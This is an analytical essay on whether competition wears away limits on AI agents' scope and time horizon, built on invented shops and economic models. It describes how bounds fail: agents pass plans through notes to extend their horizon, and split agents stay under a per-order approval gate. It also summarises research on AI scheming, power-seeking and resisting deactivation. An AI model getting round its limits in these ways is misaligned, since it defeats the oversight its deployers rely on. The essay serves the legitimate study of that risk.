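# Whether Competition Wears Away Limits on the Scope and Time Horizon of AI Agents

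## What it means to bound an AI agent, and why anyone does

An AI agent is a software system, with an AI model at its core, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot that answers a question and stops is not an agent in this sense. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, locate the difference in a loop: the system plans a step, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the result and goes round again. ("Plans" is shorthand. They mean output that would count as planning if a person had produced it.)

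A company can bound an AI agent by permitting only a few kinds of action, limiting the time it has, or requiring a person to approve the steps that matter. People who worry about AI risk have long seen such bounds as a safety measure. But the bounds may not survive competition, because firms that drop them may beat firms that keep them. That claim is hard to judge without first settling what counts as a bound, since the word covers several different restrictions, some of which restrict much less than they seem to.

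### Two retailers

Take two online shops, Alder and Birch, both invented, that sell the same kettles and pans to much the same customers. Each runs an agent that sets prices and buys stock. Neither shop built the AI model inside its agent. A developer did, meaning a company that trains models and sells access to them. Alder and Birch are deployers: they put an agent to work and decide what it may do. (One company can be both, as when a developer uses its own agent to run its own purchasing.)

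Both agents start under the same limits. Each may read stock levels and rivals' public prices, change a price by at most 10% a day, and order up to £20,000 of goods a week from twelve suppliers that the shop already uses. Neither can open customer records or sign up a new supplier. These are scope limits, which restrict the tools, accounts, money and data an agent may use and the kinds of decisions it may make. Orders above £5,000 must wait for the shop's buying manager to approve them, and this pause is called an approval gate. Each agent also stops at night and starts afresh in the morning, which is a horizon limit because it restricts how far ahead the agent works. A shop loosens its agent's bounds when it widens or removes any of these limits.

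*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) gives a finer scale for scope. At the lowest level, the system only reasons over text that someone gives it. At higher levels it gains safe internal tools, then read-only access to outside sources, then the ability to make changes that are easy to undo, and finally the ability to make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. Alder's agent has both of the last two abilities, since the shop can reverse a price change in a minute but can't easily cancel a paid order for 400 kettles. The paper treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorised it, so the manager's approval makes a bad order less likely but no easier to cancel.

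They also distinguish two kinds of pause. A checkpoint stops the agent at a fixed step, whatever it has produced. Escalation happens when the agent stops because it judges that it should not go on alone. Alder's £5,000 rule is a checkpoint, and only checkpoints are approval gates in the strict sense. Escalation is useful, but as a limit it depends on how well the agent judges its own uncertainty.

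### Four meanings of "horizon"

"Horizon" causes more trouble than "scope", since people use the one word for at least four quantities.

| Horizon | What it measures | Alder's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Run length | How long the agent works before it stops | One day |
| Memory | What passes from one run to the next | Nothing |
| Training horizon | How distant the outcomes were for which the developer rewarded the model | Set by the developer; Alder may not know it |
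| Goal horizon | How distant the outcome is that the deployer asks for | This month's profit |

How long an agent runs and how far ahead it aims can vary independently. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists "duration" among the features of a delegated task, meaning how long the task runs, from an instant to several weeks. But an agent could run for weeks while pursuing only the next ten minutes' sales, and an agent that runs for ten minutes could sign a contract meant to achieve something a year later.

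A fifth usage measures a model's ability and does not limit how long a deployer lets it run. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which is the amount of human labour the model can replace with a 50% success rate. METR has had to explain that this is not how long an AI can work independently, and the model usually does the work much faster than a person would. METR's example was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty.

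Developers can misjudge the time horizon over which they train an agent. Joseph Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes what a developer calls an "episode" from the period over which training actually penalises the model for ignoring consequences. Sometimes the two match. In one experiment with simple agents, each day's agent could take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. A standard training method taught the agents to take the 1 point, so the period that mattered in training was a single day. Other training set-ups reward the model for effects beyond the episode its developer had in mind.

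Even a clear limit on the time window for rewards may not limit an agent's goals to that window. A developer who rewards a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could end up with a model that pursues gold coins over all time, because both goals can earn the same reward within the ten minutes. Developers may also want an agent that plans beyond the window. If Alder's developer scored each day's prices by how well they seemed to serve long-run profit, the agent would get daily feedback but might still consider next year's profit when setting prices.

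### Why shorter and narrower might be safer

The simplest reason to bound an agent is that agents make mistakes and people need a chance to catch them. Safin and Balta describe a trade-off in which people correct fewer errors when they are less involved, so the agent's powers must be narrower for its work to be reliable. An agent that watches rivals' prices all night and posts a summary can run unattended because it can't change anything. An agent that pays suppliers unattended falls in the part of their scheme with the highest barriers to deployment.

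A more contested reason concerns power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". For a shop's agent, these subgoals would include getting cash and stock, gaining influence over suppliers and staying switched on. This report uses "instrumental pressure" to mean the tendency of many different goals to make resources, influence and continued operation useful.

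In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers which kinds of agent would have the least incentive to seek power. One candidate is an agent with short-term objectives, which the field calls "myopic". Gaining and using power both take time, and a myopic agent has less time for either. It also has little reason to accept a loss now for a gain later. Worrying strategies tend to involve that trade, with the agent behaving well to look trustworthy so that it can benefit later. Carlsmith adds that a myopic agent seems more likely to give up power once it has finished using it.

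Carlsmith gives no formula, but simple arithmetic shows the mechanism. Suppose Alder's agent could corner the supply of a popular kettle. Buying up the stock costs *c* pounds of profit a day for *k* days, and control of the supply then adds *g* pounds a day. The plan is profitable over a horizon of *H* days only if (*H* − *k*)*g* > *kc*, or equivalently *H* > *k*(1 + *c*/*g*). With ten days of buying at £300 a day and a later gain of £100 a day, the threshold is forty days. The agent therefore has no reason to start buying if it maximises this month's profit, but it does if its target is yearly.

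The threshold depends on *k*, though, and *k* shrinks as agents get faster and more capable. Carlsmith gives a similar caveat that a short span can be enough to do a lot of harm, particularly for a very capable system. How short a span must be to be safe therefore depends on what an agent can do in it. Alder, for example, could empty an account in its one-day run.

A shorter horizon isn't always safer, either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies a narrower problem than power, AI systems that change what their users want, and finds that shortening the horizon has three effects. It rules out any influence that takes more steps than the horizon contains. It makes slow influence less worthwhile, as the arithmetic above shows. But it also makes the system ignore long-term harm. In the paper's clickbait example, a recommender that looks one step ahead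 always serves clickbait, while one that plans further avoids it because users who feel cheated stop trusting the recommendations. Alder could have the same problem. An agent that maximises today's margin might charge £30 for a replacement lid, since losing the customer's future business doesn't reduce today's margin.

Carlsmith's other candidate is specialisation. A system that is good at one branch of science, and bad at hacking, persuasion and military strategy, seems to him much less dangerous than a generalist and about as useful for curing cancer. But he warns that some specialities are dangerous on their own. A system that excels only at breaking into computers and copying itself, for example, could spread very widely. He also warns that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems can end up acting as one general agent. Both warnings apply to scope limits too, although these restrict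 what a system is allowed to do, while specialisation limits what it is able to do.

How much weight this deserves depends on whether instrumental pressure is real, which philosophers dispute. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would help it realise its goals. People often pass up large gains on principle. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to the thesis but finds that it often predicts little, because in many situations no option clearly brings more power than another. The prediction is sharper for agents with a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that buys kettles has no such chance, so for Alder and Birch today the case for bounds rests mostly on the risk of ordinary error. The argument about power bears on much more capable agents, and on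 whether limits that firms give up now would still be available when needed.

### Bounded, weak, advisory, trusted

A bounded agent is one under effective limits on scope and time horizon. It may be highly capable, though it is easily mistaken for a weak agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers decide an agent's autonomy, the extent to which its design lets it operate without its user, separately from its capability. A model that does very well on benchmarks has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre one can run alone on a simple, well-scoped task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes a procedure that rates what an agent can do and how much autonomy it may have separately. The capability rating sets the maximum autonomy, but an agent may be given less.

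When the developer releases a better model, limits that came from the old model's weakness disappear, but a bound stays, though perhaps not at full strength. Carlsmith compares a bound to not giving a contractor access to the company bank account. If the contractor is a good enough hacker, the precaution fails, and the employer may never find out.

An advisory system is different because it takes no action in the business. If Alder's software only recommended prices and an employee typed them in, every change would pass through a person. This is a safeguard only as long as the employee checks the recommendations, rather than typing in several hundred a day without looking.

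Carlsmith sorts the ways of keeping a system from seeking power into control of its objectives, its capabilities and its circumstances. Trusting an agent means relying on the first. Spending caps and approval gates control its circumstances, and they are attractive because they are supposed to hold even if the agent's goals are wrong. Horizon limits can control either circumstances or objectives. Switching the agent off at night changes its circumstances, but training it to care only about today is an attempt to shape its objectives, and so needs some of the trust that bounds were meant to make unnecessary.

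### Stated and effective limits

An agent's stated limit is the one in its settings or the policy. Its effective limit is whatever constrains what it brings about. The two are roughly the same in Alder's first arrangement, but they can diverge without anyone editing a setting.

Suppose Birch restarts its agent every hour and lets each run read notes left by the one before. At nine o'clock the agent writes that a supplier is running low and that it should buy 200 kettles a day until Friday. At ten the next run reads the note and carries on with the plan. Under the definitions that Reid and colleagues use, each running instance is a separate agent and a shared file is a link between agents, so Birch has a chain of agents passing along a plan. Each run lasts an hour, but the effective horizon is as long as the notes allow. Wiping the file would shorten it, though perhaps not all the way to an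 hour, because open orders and yesterday's prices also carry information forward. Restricting the notes to a few fixed fields, such as stock counts, would let facts through and make it harder to pass on a plan.

Limits on scope can fail in a similar way. Birch might replace its one agent with ten narrow ones under a coordinator: one reads rivals' prices, another sets Birch's own, and the other eight each buy for one department. Each agent can do little alone, but the coordinator can do everything that any of them can. If the £5,000 gate applies to each order separately, the eight buyers can spend £4,900 apiece, or £39,200 in all, without a manager seeing any of the orders. Reid and colleagues warn that groups of agents can acquire capabilities that no member has, and that an agent receiving a request from another tends to assume that someone has approved it. The whole group's scope is what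 matters, so the spending cap and the gate have to apply to its total.

The third case is a trading program that buys and sells shares for years without a break, under a strict position limit, a cap on how many shares it may hold at any moment. Although there is almost no limit on how long it runs, it is a bounded agent in most of the ways that matter if it looks only a few seconds ahead, keeps no record of past trades and can act in only one market. Feng and colleagues give a milder example, an agent that does calculations in the background all day, unsupervised, with a calculator as its only tool. That agent has high autonomy but very little reach.

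The position limit, however, caps how much the program holds and does not limit how often it trades. Suppose the cap is 1,000 shares and a faulty program loses a penny a share each time it buys and sells that many. It loses £10 per round trip, so 10,000 round trips in a day would lose £100,000 without the program ever exceeding its limit.

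## The argument and the economics behind it

A deployer that sets a limit can also remove it, often by editing one line in a settings file. How long bounds last therefore depends on whether deployers go on wanting them. The argument that competition will make them stop has five premises:

1. Loosening an agent's limits improves the deployer's results.
2. Some rival will loosen.
3. The market rewards that rival, and fast enough to matter.
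4. The deployer does not bear enough of the added risk to hold back.
5. No outside rule binds all the rivals.

The conclusion is that an industry in which most firms keep their agents bounded will not stay that way, though a few bounded agents could still survive.

Firms gain nothing from loosening limits if it doesn't improve results, and people disagree about whether it does (premise 1). The writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents with more freedom will outperform more restricted tools, while the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that long-term planning brings such a large advantage. If the market takes decades to reward loosening, firms and governments have time to respond. If a firm pays for all the damage its agent does, self-interest is enough to make it keep the limits that are worth their cost. A rule that binds every rival removes the advantage of loosening.

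Premise 2 is unnecessary when loosening limits is the more profitable choice whatever other firms do, because every profit-seeking firm will then loosen them, not only an unusually reckless one. The premise matters when firms differ in caution, because one incautious firm may be enough to start the process.

The argument also requires that competition cause the loosening. Even a shop with no rivals would drop an approval gate that cost more in wages than it saved in bad orders, so the argument concerns only the extra loosening that firms do because of their rivals, perhaps against their own better judgement. Carlsmith expects this pressure and thinks it will extend to automating the pursuit of long-term aims, in which case it would weaken horizon limits as well as scope limits.

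### Replacement and imitation

Suppose Birch raises its agent's weekly spending cap from £20,000 to £50,000 and profits from the change. Alder could keep its own cap and lose customers until Birch has most of the trade. This version of the argument is called replacement, and in it bounded firms shrink. Alder could instead raise its cap too, in which case neither shop need lose much. This version is called imitation, and in it bounded firms loosen their limits.

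An identity from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, separates the two. Give each firm a looseness score *z* between 0 and 1, and let *w* be the factor by which the firm grows in a year. If every average is weighted by the firms' starting sizes, the industry's average looseness changes by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

The covariance term measures replacement and is positive when looser firms grow faster. The other term measures imitation and is positive when firms loosen their own limits. Suppose Alder and Birch are the same size and score 0 and 1 for looseness, so the average is 0.5. If Birch grows by 20% while Alder stays the same size, the average rises to about 0.55. If instead neither grows and Alder moves halfway to Birch's settings, which it could do in an afternoon, the average rises to 0.75.

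The two versions would leave different evidence. Under replacement, each firm's limits stay roughly constant while firms with tighter limits lose sales, close or are sold, so the growth gap should show in company accounts. Under imitation, firms loosen their own limits soon after a rival's looser limits become visible, and market shares may hardly move. Someone who watched only market shares could therefore miss competitive pressure that had already changed firms' limits.

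Imitation also starts more easily than replacement, which happens only if loosening limits is actually profitable. For imitation, managers need only believe that it is, and they may copy a rival whose success has some other cause. A wave of loosening is weak evidence for the argument by itself, because firms also loosen limits when a new model makes fewer mistakes, and they would do so without rivals. Better evidence would be that firms loosen limits more in crowded markets than in concentrated ones, or just after a competitor does.

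### Tasks that consist in beating a rival

An agent that files Alder's tax return has a fixed standard to meet. Once the return is correct and on time, giving the agent more freedom adds little. Alder's pricing agent has to keep Alder's prices below Birch's, so no fixed level of performance is enough. A task like this, where success depends on how a rival does, is a relative deliverable.

Suppose two shops, Alder and Birch, use AI agents to price their kettles, and customers buy from whichever shop is cheaper at that moment. Alder's agent may change prices only at nine each morning, which works while Birch has the same rule. Then Birch lets its agent change prices at any time. At five past nine the agent undercuts Alder by a penny, and Birch gets most of the day's trade, even though Alder's agent works as well as it did the week before. Alder responds by allowing hourly changes, then changes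 every minute. In the end neither shop has an edge, and both have given up the daily pause in which an employee could have looked at the prices.

Relative deliverables strengthen the argument in two ways. A firm that loosens its limits is rewarded quickly, because it takes customers directly from a competitor. And once every firm has loosened its limits, the gains cancel but the added risks remain. Still, an agent doesn't necessarily need more freedom to win at a relative task. Alder might do better by forecasting demand more accurately and keeping the nine o'clock rule. Many real tasks are also only partly relative. A customer wants a lower price than Birch's but also wants the kettle to arrive, and beyond a certain point Alder can't improve delivery much.

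### Selection without anyone intending it

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, treats this kind of competition as evolution. The paper uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants spread faster than others (differential fitness). These conditions don't require genes, so AI agents would meet them if firms give their agents different goals and constraints, new agents copy or learn from old ones, and the more useful agents spread faster.

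Hendrycks expects ordinary office decisions to loosen the limits on agents. People first check an agent's work carefully. After months or years without finding anything to correct, they stop checking to save time. Then they replace detailed instructions with open-ended ones, and because open-ended goals need more means, they give the agent bank accounts, control of other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, restates the argument more briefly.

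On this argument, the less constrained agent would win because it has more options. Hendrycks compares an agent under the rule "never break the law" with one told only to avoid getting caught. The second agent may rarely break the law, but when doing so would help it, it has an option that the first lacks. The same reasoning applies to scope limits, since an agent with more tools can always ignore the extra ones.

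This argument works only if the agent chooses well. An agent that makes mistakes can do worse with more options, because it has more ways to go wrong. The economics of delegation shows that even a faultless agent can do worse with more options when its rivals respond to what it is allowed to do.

The three conditions are also easy to meet, and meeting them shows only that some selection happens, not that it is strong or that it favours loose limits over reliability. In one of Hendrycks's own examples, users abandoned Microsoft's browser Internet Explorer partly because it had a reputation for being unstable and insecure, so safety was among the traits that helped its competitors. The example also involves both replacement and imitation. Internet Explorer died out, but Microsoft still makes a browser, now built on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

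Hendrycks holds that selection will favour selfish agents, which deceive people, seek power and resist deactivation. The argument about bounds doesn't need this claim, since competition could erode spending caps even if the claim were false. He also grants that selection depends on competition, and that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop it.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a more pessimistic model of selection among machines, by Ely and Szentes. Machines in this model can produce either goods for people or more machines, and some "mutant" machines make copies of themselves faster than one for one. If buyers can't perfectly tell mutants from well-functioning machines, the mutants take over in every stable equilibrium, and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends heavily on buyers being unable to tell the machines apart, which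 is an assumption of the model and not a finding about agents on sale today.

### Why an owner might want an agent more aggressive than the owner is

Evolutionary arguments treat firms as drifting towards looser limits. The theory of strategic delegation shows how well-informed, calculating owners could choose looser limits deliberately. Strategic delegation means giving a manager or agent a mandate that differs from one's own aim because rivals will react to the mandate. Economists developed the theory to explain managers' pay. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) found that an owner who cares only about profit should almost never tell a manager to maximise profit.

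Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price is 40 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Each owner first gives its agent a mandate. The agents learn both mandates and then choose their outputs at the same time.

An agent told to treat the unit cost as *m*₁ chooses the output *q*₁ that maximises (40 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *m*₁)*q*₁. Setting the derivative to zero gives *q*₁ = (40 − *q*₂ − *m*₁)/2, and the other agent does the same sum with its own mandate *m*₂. Solving the two equations together gives

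*q*₁ = (40 − 2*m*₁ + *m*₂)/3

and the mirror image for *q*₂. If both owners ask for plain profit, so that *m*₁ = *m*₂ = 10, each agent produces 10 units, the price is 20, and each firm earns (20 − 10) × 10 = 100.

Now one owner tells its agent to treat the cost as 4, though the owner still counts profit at the true cost of 10. That agent produces (40 − 8 + 10)/3 = 14 units and the rival's produces (40 − 20 + 4)/3 = 8. The price falls to 18, so the first firm earns 8 × 14 = 112 and the rival earns 8 × 8 = 64. If both owners give the same instruction, each agent produces 12, the price is 16, and each firm earns 6 × 12 = 72.

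| First firm's mandate | Second firm treats cost as 10 | Second firm treats cost as 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat cost as 10 | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| Treat cost as 4 | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other owner does, each does better with the aggressive mandate (112 beats 100, and 72 beats 64), yet both would prefer 100 each to 72 each. The cost of 4 comes from a formula by Fershtman and Judd, who let owners pay managers for a mixture of profit and sales. With these numbers, the formula puts a weight of 0.4 on profit and 0.6 on sales revenue, so the manager counts two-fifths of the true cost. When both owners use these weights, neither gains by changing the mandate.

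The first firm gains 12 only because the rival's agent sees that it faces an aggressive seller and cuts its output from 10 to 8. If the rival had kept its output at 10 while the first firm sold 14, the price would have been 16 and the first firm would have earned 84.

The mandate relaxes the rule that every extra sale must add to the firm's profit, which is a different sort of limit from a spending cap. But the same structure applies to any loosening that makes rivals back off. With human agents, this game has some bounds because an owner can't freely choose what a manager wants. Hadfield and Koh point out that deployers could choose an AI agent's objectives much more flexibly. They imagine a game in which people choose their agents' reward functions and the agents then bargain over a surplus. They don't solve the game, and they leave it as an open question for economists whether it could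 lead to a race to the bottom that destroys part of the surplus.

Competition that wears down a mandate can be good for the public even when it hurts the firms. In the duopoly, the price falls from 20 to 16 and consumers buy 24 units instead of 20. Consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they do pay, rises from 200 to 288. The firms together lose 56, so the market as a whole gains 32. To show that the erosion of limits is bad, the argument therefore needs some harm that the price doesn't include, which is why premise 4 matters so much.

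### Price competition and hidden mandates

The result reverses when firms compete on price and their goods differ a little, so that a small price rise doesn't drive every customer away. Suppose each firm sells 40 − 2*p* + *r* units, where *p* is its own price and *r* its rival's, and the unit cost is again 10. If both agents maximise profit, both charge 20 and each firm earns 200. If one owner tells its agent to treat the cost as 11.50, that agent charges 20.80 and the rival's agent raises its price to 20.20. The first firm then earns about 201 and the rival about 208. If both owners do this, both agents charge 21 and each firm earns 209.

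Each owner here gains by holding its agent back, whatever the other does, because a rival facing a less aggressive seller raises its own price. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegation pushes firms that compete on quantity towards the outcome of perfect competition and firms that compete on price towards the collusive outcome. So a rule that stops Alder's agent from undercutting Birch could be stable and profitable for both shops, but their customers would pay higher prices.

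This affects how widely the argument applies, because many agents set prices. If Alder and Birch compete mainly on price, but differ enough in location or delivery to keep some customers loyal, strategic delegation gives them no reason to loosen the limits on their pricing agents. If the shops sold identical kettles to customers who always chose the cheaper one, the model would not apply, and the undercutting race described earlier would be a better guide.

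Everything so far also assumes that each agent knows the other's mandate. Suppose the first owner secretly tells its agent to treat the cost as 4, and the rival's agent, expecting an ordinary profit-maximiser, produces its usual 10. The first agent produces 13, the price is 17, and its owner earns 91. That is 9 less than the owner would earn by telling its agent to maximise profit, because the rival does not cut its output in response to a mandate it doesn't know about.

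Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concludes that an unobservable contract cannot commit an agent if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between owner and agent, such as shirking and risk sharing, and if the two have the same preferences over income and effort. He adds that these conditions typically fail, and that a contract written only to deal with ordinary problems may then commit the agent as a side effect. So secrecy weakens the incentive but does not always remove it. Public announcements are not a full solution either, because an owner might privately renegotiate the announced contract. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, analysed that case and found that whether announcements still commit anyone depends on how the agents' actions interact and on how directly a rival's actions affect each owner.

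It is unclear which case applies to AI agents. A deployer's instructions are private and can change at any time, so rivals have little reason to rely on an announced mandate. But Fershtman and Judd defend their assumption by noting that managers who interact repeatedly would probably learn one another's true incentives. Birch's agent watches Alder's public prices all day, so it might learn the incentives of Alder's agent quickly.

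Evidence from human managers is mixed. Bloomfield found that firms adjust their production when rivals disclose that they pay chief executives for revenue, but found no similar evidence when rivals don't disclose it, which fits the theory well. However, the estimates in *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) did not confirm the model's predictions, and the effects of profits and sales on pay varied greatly across firms and industries. Firms also need not all end up alike. Mujumdar and Pal, in *Strategic Managerial Incentives in a Two Period Cournot Duopoly*, showed that when two firms compete over two periods and costs stay level or fall moderately, there is an equilibrium in which one owner asks for profit and the other for sales revenue. The firm asked for profit may even earn more. In such a market, a restrained agent could survive beside an unrestrained one.

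### Who pays when an agent fails

Premise 4 concerns the split between private loss, which falls on the deployer, and external loss, which falls on everyone else. Suppose loosening an agent's limits would gain a firm $2 million a year but add a 1% yearly chance of a serious failure that would cost the firm $50 million and others $400 million. The firm's expected loss is 1% of $50 million, or $0.5 million a year, so loosening looks worth $1.5 million a year and the firm goes ahead. The total expected loss is 1% of $450 million, or $4.5 million a year. Even if the whole $2 million is a real saving, society is worse off by an average of $2.5 million a year. If the firm merely took the $2 million from its rivals, society is worse off by the full $4.5 million.

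The firm would hold back only if its share of the damage exceeded $200 million, four times its actual share. A liability rule could in principle make the firm bear that much, if it had the money to pay.

Competition does not affect this decision, since a monopolist with the same costs and benefits would also loosen the limit. It matters when the direct benefit is smaller. Suppose loosening saves only $0.3 million a year. A firm without rivals keeps the limit, because the saving is less than its expected loss of $0.5 million. But if rivals have already loosened and the firm is losing $1 million a year in sales as a result, loosening is worth $1.3 million, so it loosens too. In this middle range, where competition changes the firm's decision, the argument adds something to the ordinary point that firms neglect other people's losses.

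Limits differ in how much of the harm they prevent would fall on the deployer. When Alder's agent orders 400 kettles that nobody wants, Alder pays for nearly all of the mistake, so it has good reason to keep the £5,000 approval gate if the gate prevents more loss than it costs. When an agent leaks customers' data or disrupts a market with faulty orders, most of the harm may fall on others. Limits that protect the deployer's own money are therefore likely to last longer than limits that protect other people.

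Experience corrects a firm's judgement slowly. A firm that loosens its limits and has a 1% yearly chance of failure has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. Its managers would see the same clean record if the risk were zero, so even a careful company can remove oversight in the way Hendrycks describes. Ten years without a failure are good evidence against a 20% yearly risk but almost no evidence against a 1% risk. An industry learns faster than a single firm, because among twenty firms with independent 1% risks, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is about 18%. However, the other firms still have to hear of the failure and believe that it could happen to them.

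### How fast a market selects

For replacement, premise 3 depends on growth rates. If a loosened firm and a bounded one start at the same size and the loosened one grows faster by *g* a year, compounded continuously, it is e^(*gt*) times as large after *t* years. It reaches nine times the size, or 90% of the two firms' combined sales, when *t* = ln 9/*g*. That takes about 44 years with an advantage of 5 percentage points a year and about 4.4 years with an advantage of 50 points. If the loosened firm is a newcomer that starts with 1% of the combined sales, it needs about 92 years with the smaller advantage, or 9.2 with the larger, to match the bounded firm's size.

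An advantage may not last 44 years, because the bounded firm can copy its rival, a government can legislate, or a better bounded product can appear. The loosened firm also has more time to suffer a serious failure. At a 1% yearly risk, the chance of at least one is about 36% over 44 years and about 4% over 4.4 years. In a slow market, accidents therefore have some chance of hurting the firms that took the risk, if the private loss is large enough, but a fast market can be decided before the accidents happen.

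A yearly gain of $2 million doesn't determine how fast a firm grows, either. It is too small to notice for a firm with $10 billion in sales, but a firm with $10 million in sales could use it to fund price cuts that take customers from its competitors. The owner might also take the money out of the business, in which case loosening the limits is profitable but doesn't make the firm grow.

This arithmetic doesn't limit imitation, whose speed depends on how soon managers notice what a rival has done and decide to copy it. Hendrycks argues that the speed of evolution depends on the number of generations, not years, and that AI generations could be very short. That seems right for agents, since a deployer can replace one version with another in a day, but firms turn over more slowly. The argument is therefore more plausible as a forecast of agents' settings than of which companies will exist.

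### The race between developers

The best-known formal model of cutting safety to stay ahead is about developers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

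A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety. When μ is small, a team can overtake others by taking risks.

The model has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by moving alone, under each of three assumptions about what teams know. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each team's safety is μ/(*en*), capped at 1. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, its safety is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), also capped at 1. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins and takes only enough risk to keep the second team from trying to overtake it, so its safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*.

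With μ = 2 and the greatest enmity (*e* = 1), their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make disaster more likely here. A team in a crowded race is less likely to win, so it loses less by making its own victory riskier. Information also raises the chance of disaster, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. With these numbers, two teams take no risks if they know nothing about their own or each other's strength. If they know each other's strength, the chance of disaster is 42%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front.

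Neither effect always holds. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. When enmity and the value of skill are both low, full information can be safer than private information.

This carries over only partly to Alder and Birch. Developers in the model run one race for one prize, whereas deployers sell every day, several of them can do well at once, and a firm that falls behind can change its settings next month. The model also assumes that the reckless team loses everything in a disaster, so by its own reckoning it isn't pushing the loss onto outsiders. It risks disaster because enmity makes losing the race nearly as bad. For a shop, the closest equivalent is bankruptcy. A firm that expects to close if it keeps its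 agent's limits has little left to lose from a failure, so it may loosen them even when the private loss is large.

### The AI Layoff Trap

More recently, *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) applies similar reasoning to firms that replace workers with AI. In their model, the shared harm is lost demand, because laid-off workers spend less and the firms that laid them off sell to those same workers.

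Each of *N* identical firms chooses what fraction of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the firm *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Each further task is harder to automate, and a constant *k* sets how steeply the difficulty rises. Each automated task also removes ℓ of spending on the industry's products. This loss equals the worker's wage, times the share of that wage that no new job or benefit replaces, times the fraction of income that workers spend in the industry. The lost spending is spread over all *N* firms, so the firm that automates loses only ℓ/*N* per task.

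It therefore automates a fraction (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its tasks. Firms acting together to maximise their joint profit would automate (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. The difference, ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, grows with the number of firms and is zero for a monopolist, who bears the whole loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with an AI that costs 30% of the wage and workers who spend half their income in the industry and replace 30% of lost wages with other income. With the wage set to 1, that gives *s* = 0.7 and ℓ = 0.35. With seven firms and *k* = 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all of them would be better off at 35%. Automating 65% still raises each firm's profit, but by only about a quarter as much as automating 35% would.

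A firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do. Each would over-automate even if it foresaw the result perfectly and trusted the others to hold back, so the result holds without premise 2, that some rival will move first. When automation is equally easy for every task and the lost demand per task exceeds the saving, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which all firms automate everything and all earn less than if none had. Better AI widens the gap. A firm whose AI produces more than its workers did expects to gain market share, but when every firm uses such AI, shares don't change. The paper calls this a Red Queen effect, and the same mechanism operates in a relative deliverable.

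In the model, if *M* of the *N* firms agree to limit automation, they take into account only *M*/*N* of the lost demand, so some excess automation remains unless every firm joins. Each member also gains by breaking the agreement, and its rivals can't easily check how much it has automated. Only a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss it causes to rivals, removes the whole excess in the model.

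The authors acknowledge that the model has only one industry, one period and identical firms, and that layoffs haven't yet reached the scale at which the effect would show clearly in profits. The result also depends on displaced workers ending up poorer. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little rather than too much.

Automating a task differs from loosening the limits on an agent, though the two overlap, since removing an approval gate saves the wage of the person who used to approve. The bigger difference is who bears the losses. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the firms themselves lose demand, so an agreement that covered every firm and held would benefit them all. When agents fail, most of the loss may fall outside the industry. If Alder and Birch loosen limits only to take customers from each other, their gains cancel and each is left with its own added risk, so both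 would benefit from an agreement to keep the limits. But if loosening saves each shop money whatever the other does, and outsiders bear most of the harm from failures, the two could agree to loosen the limits.

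## Whether broader and longer-running agents perform better

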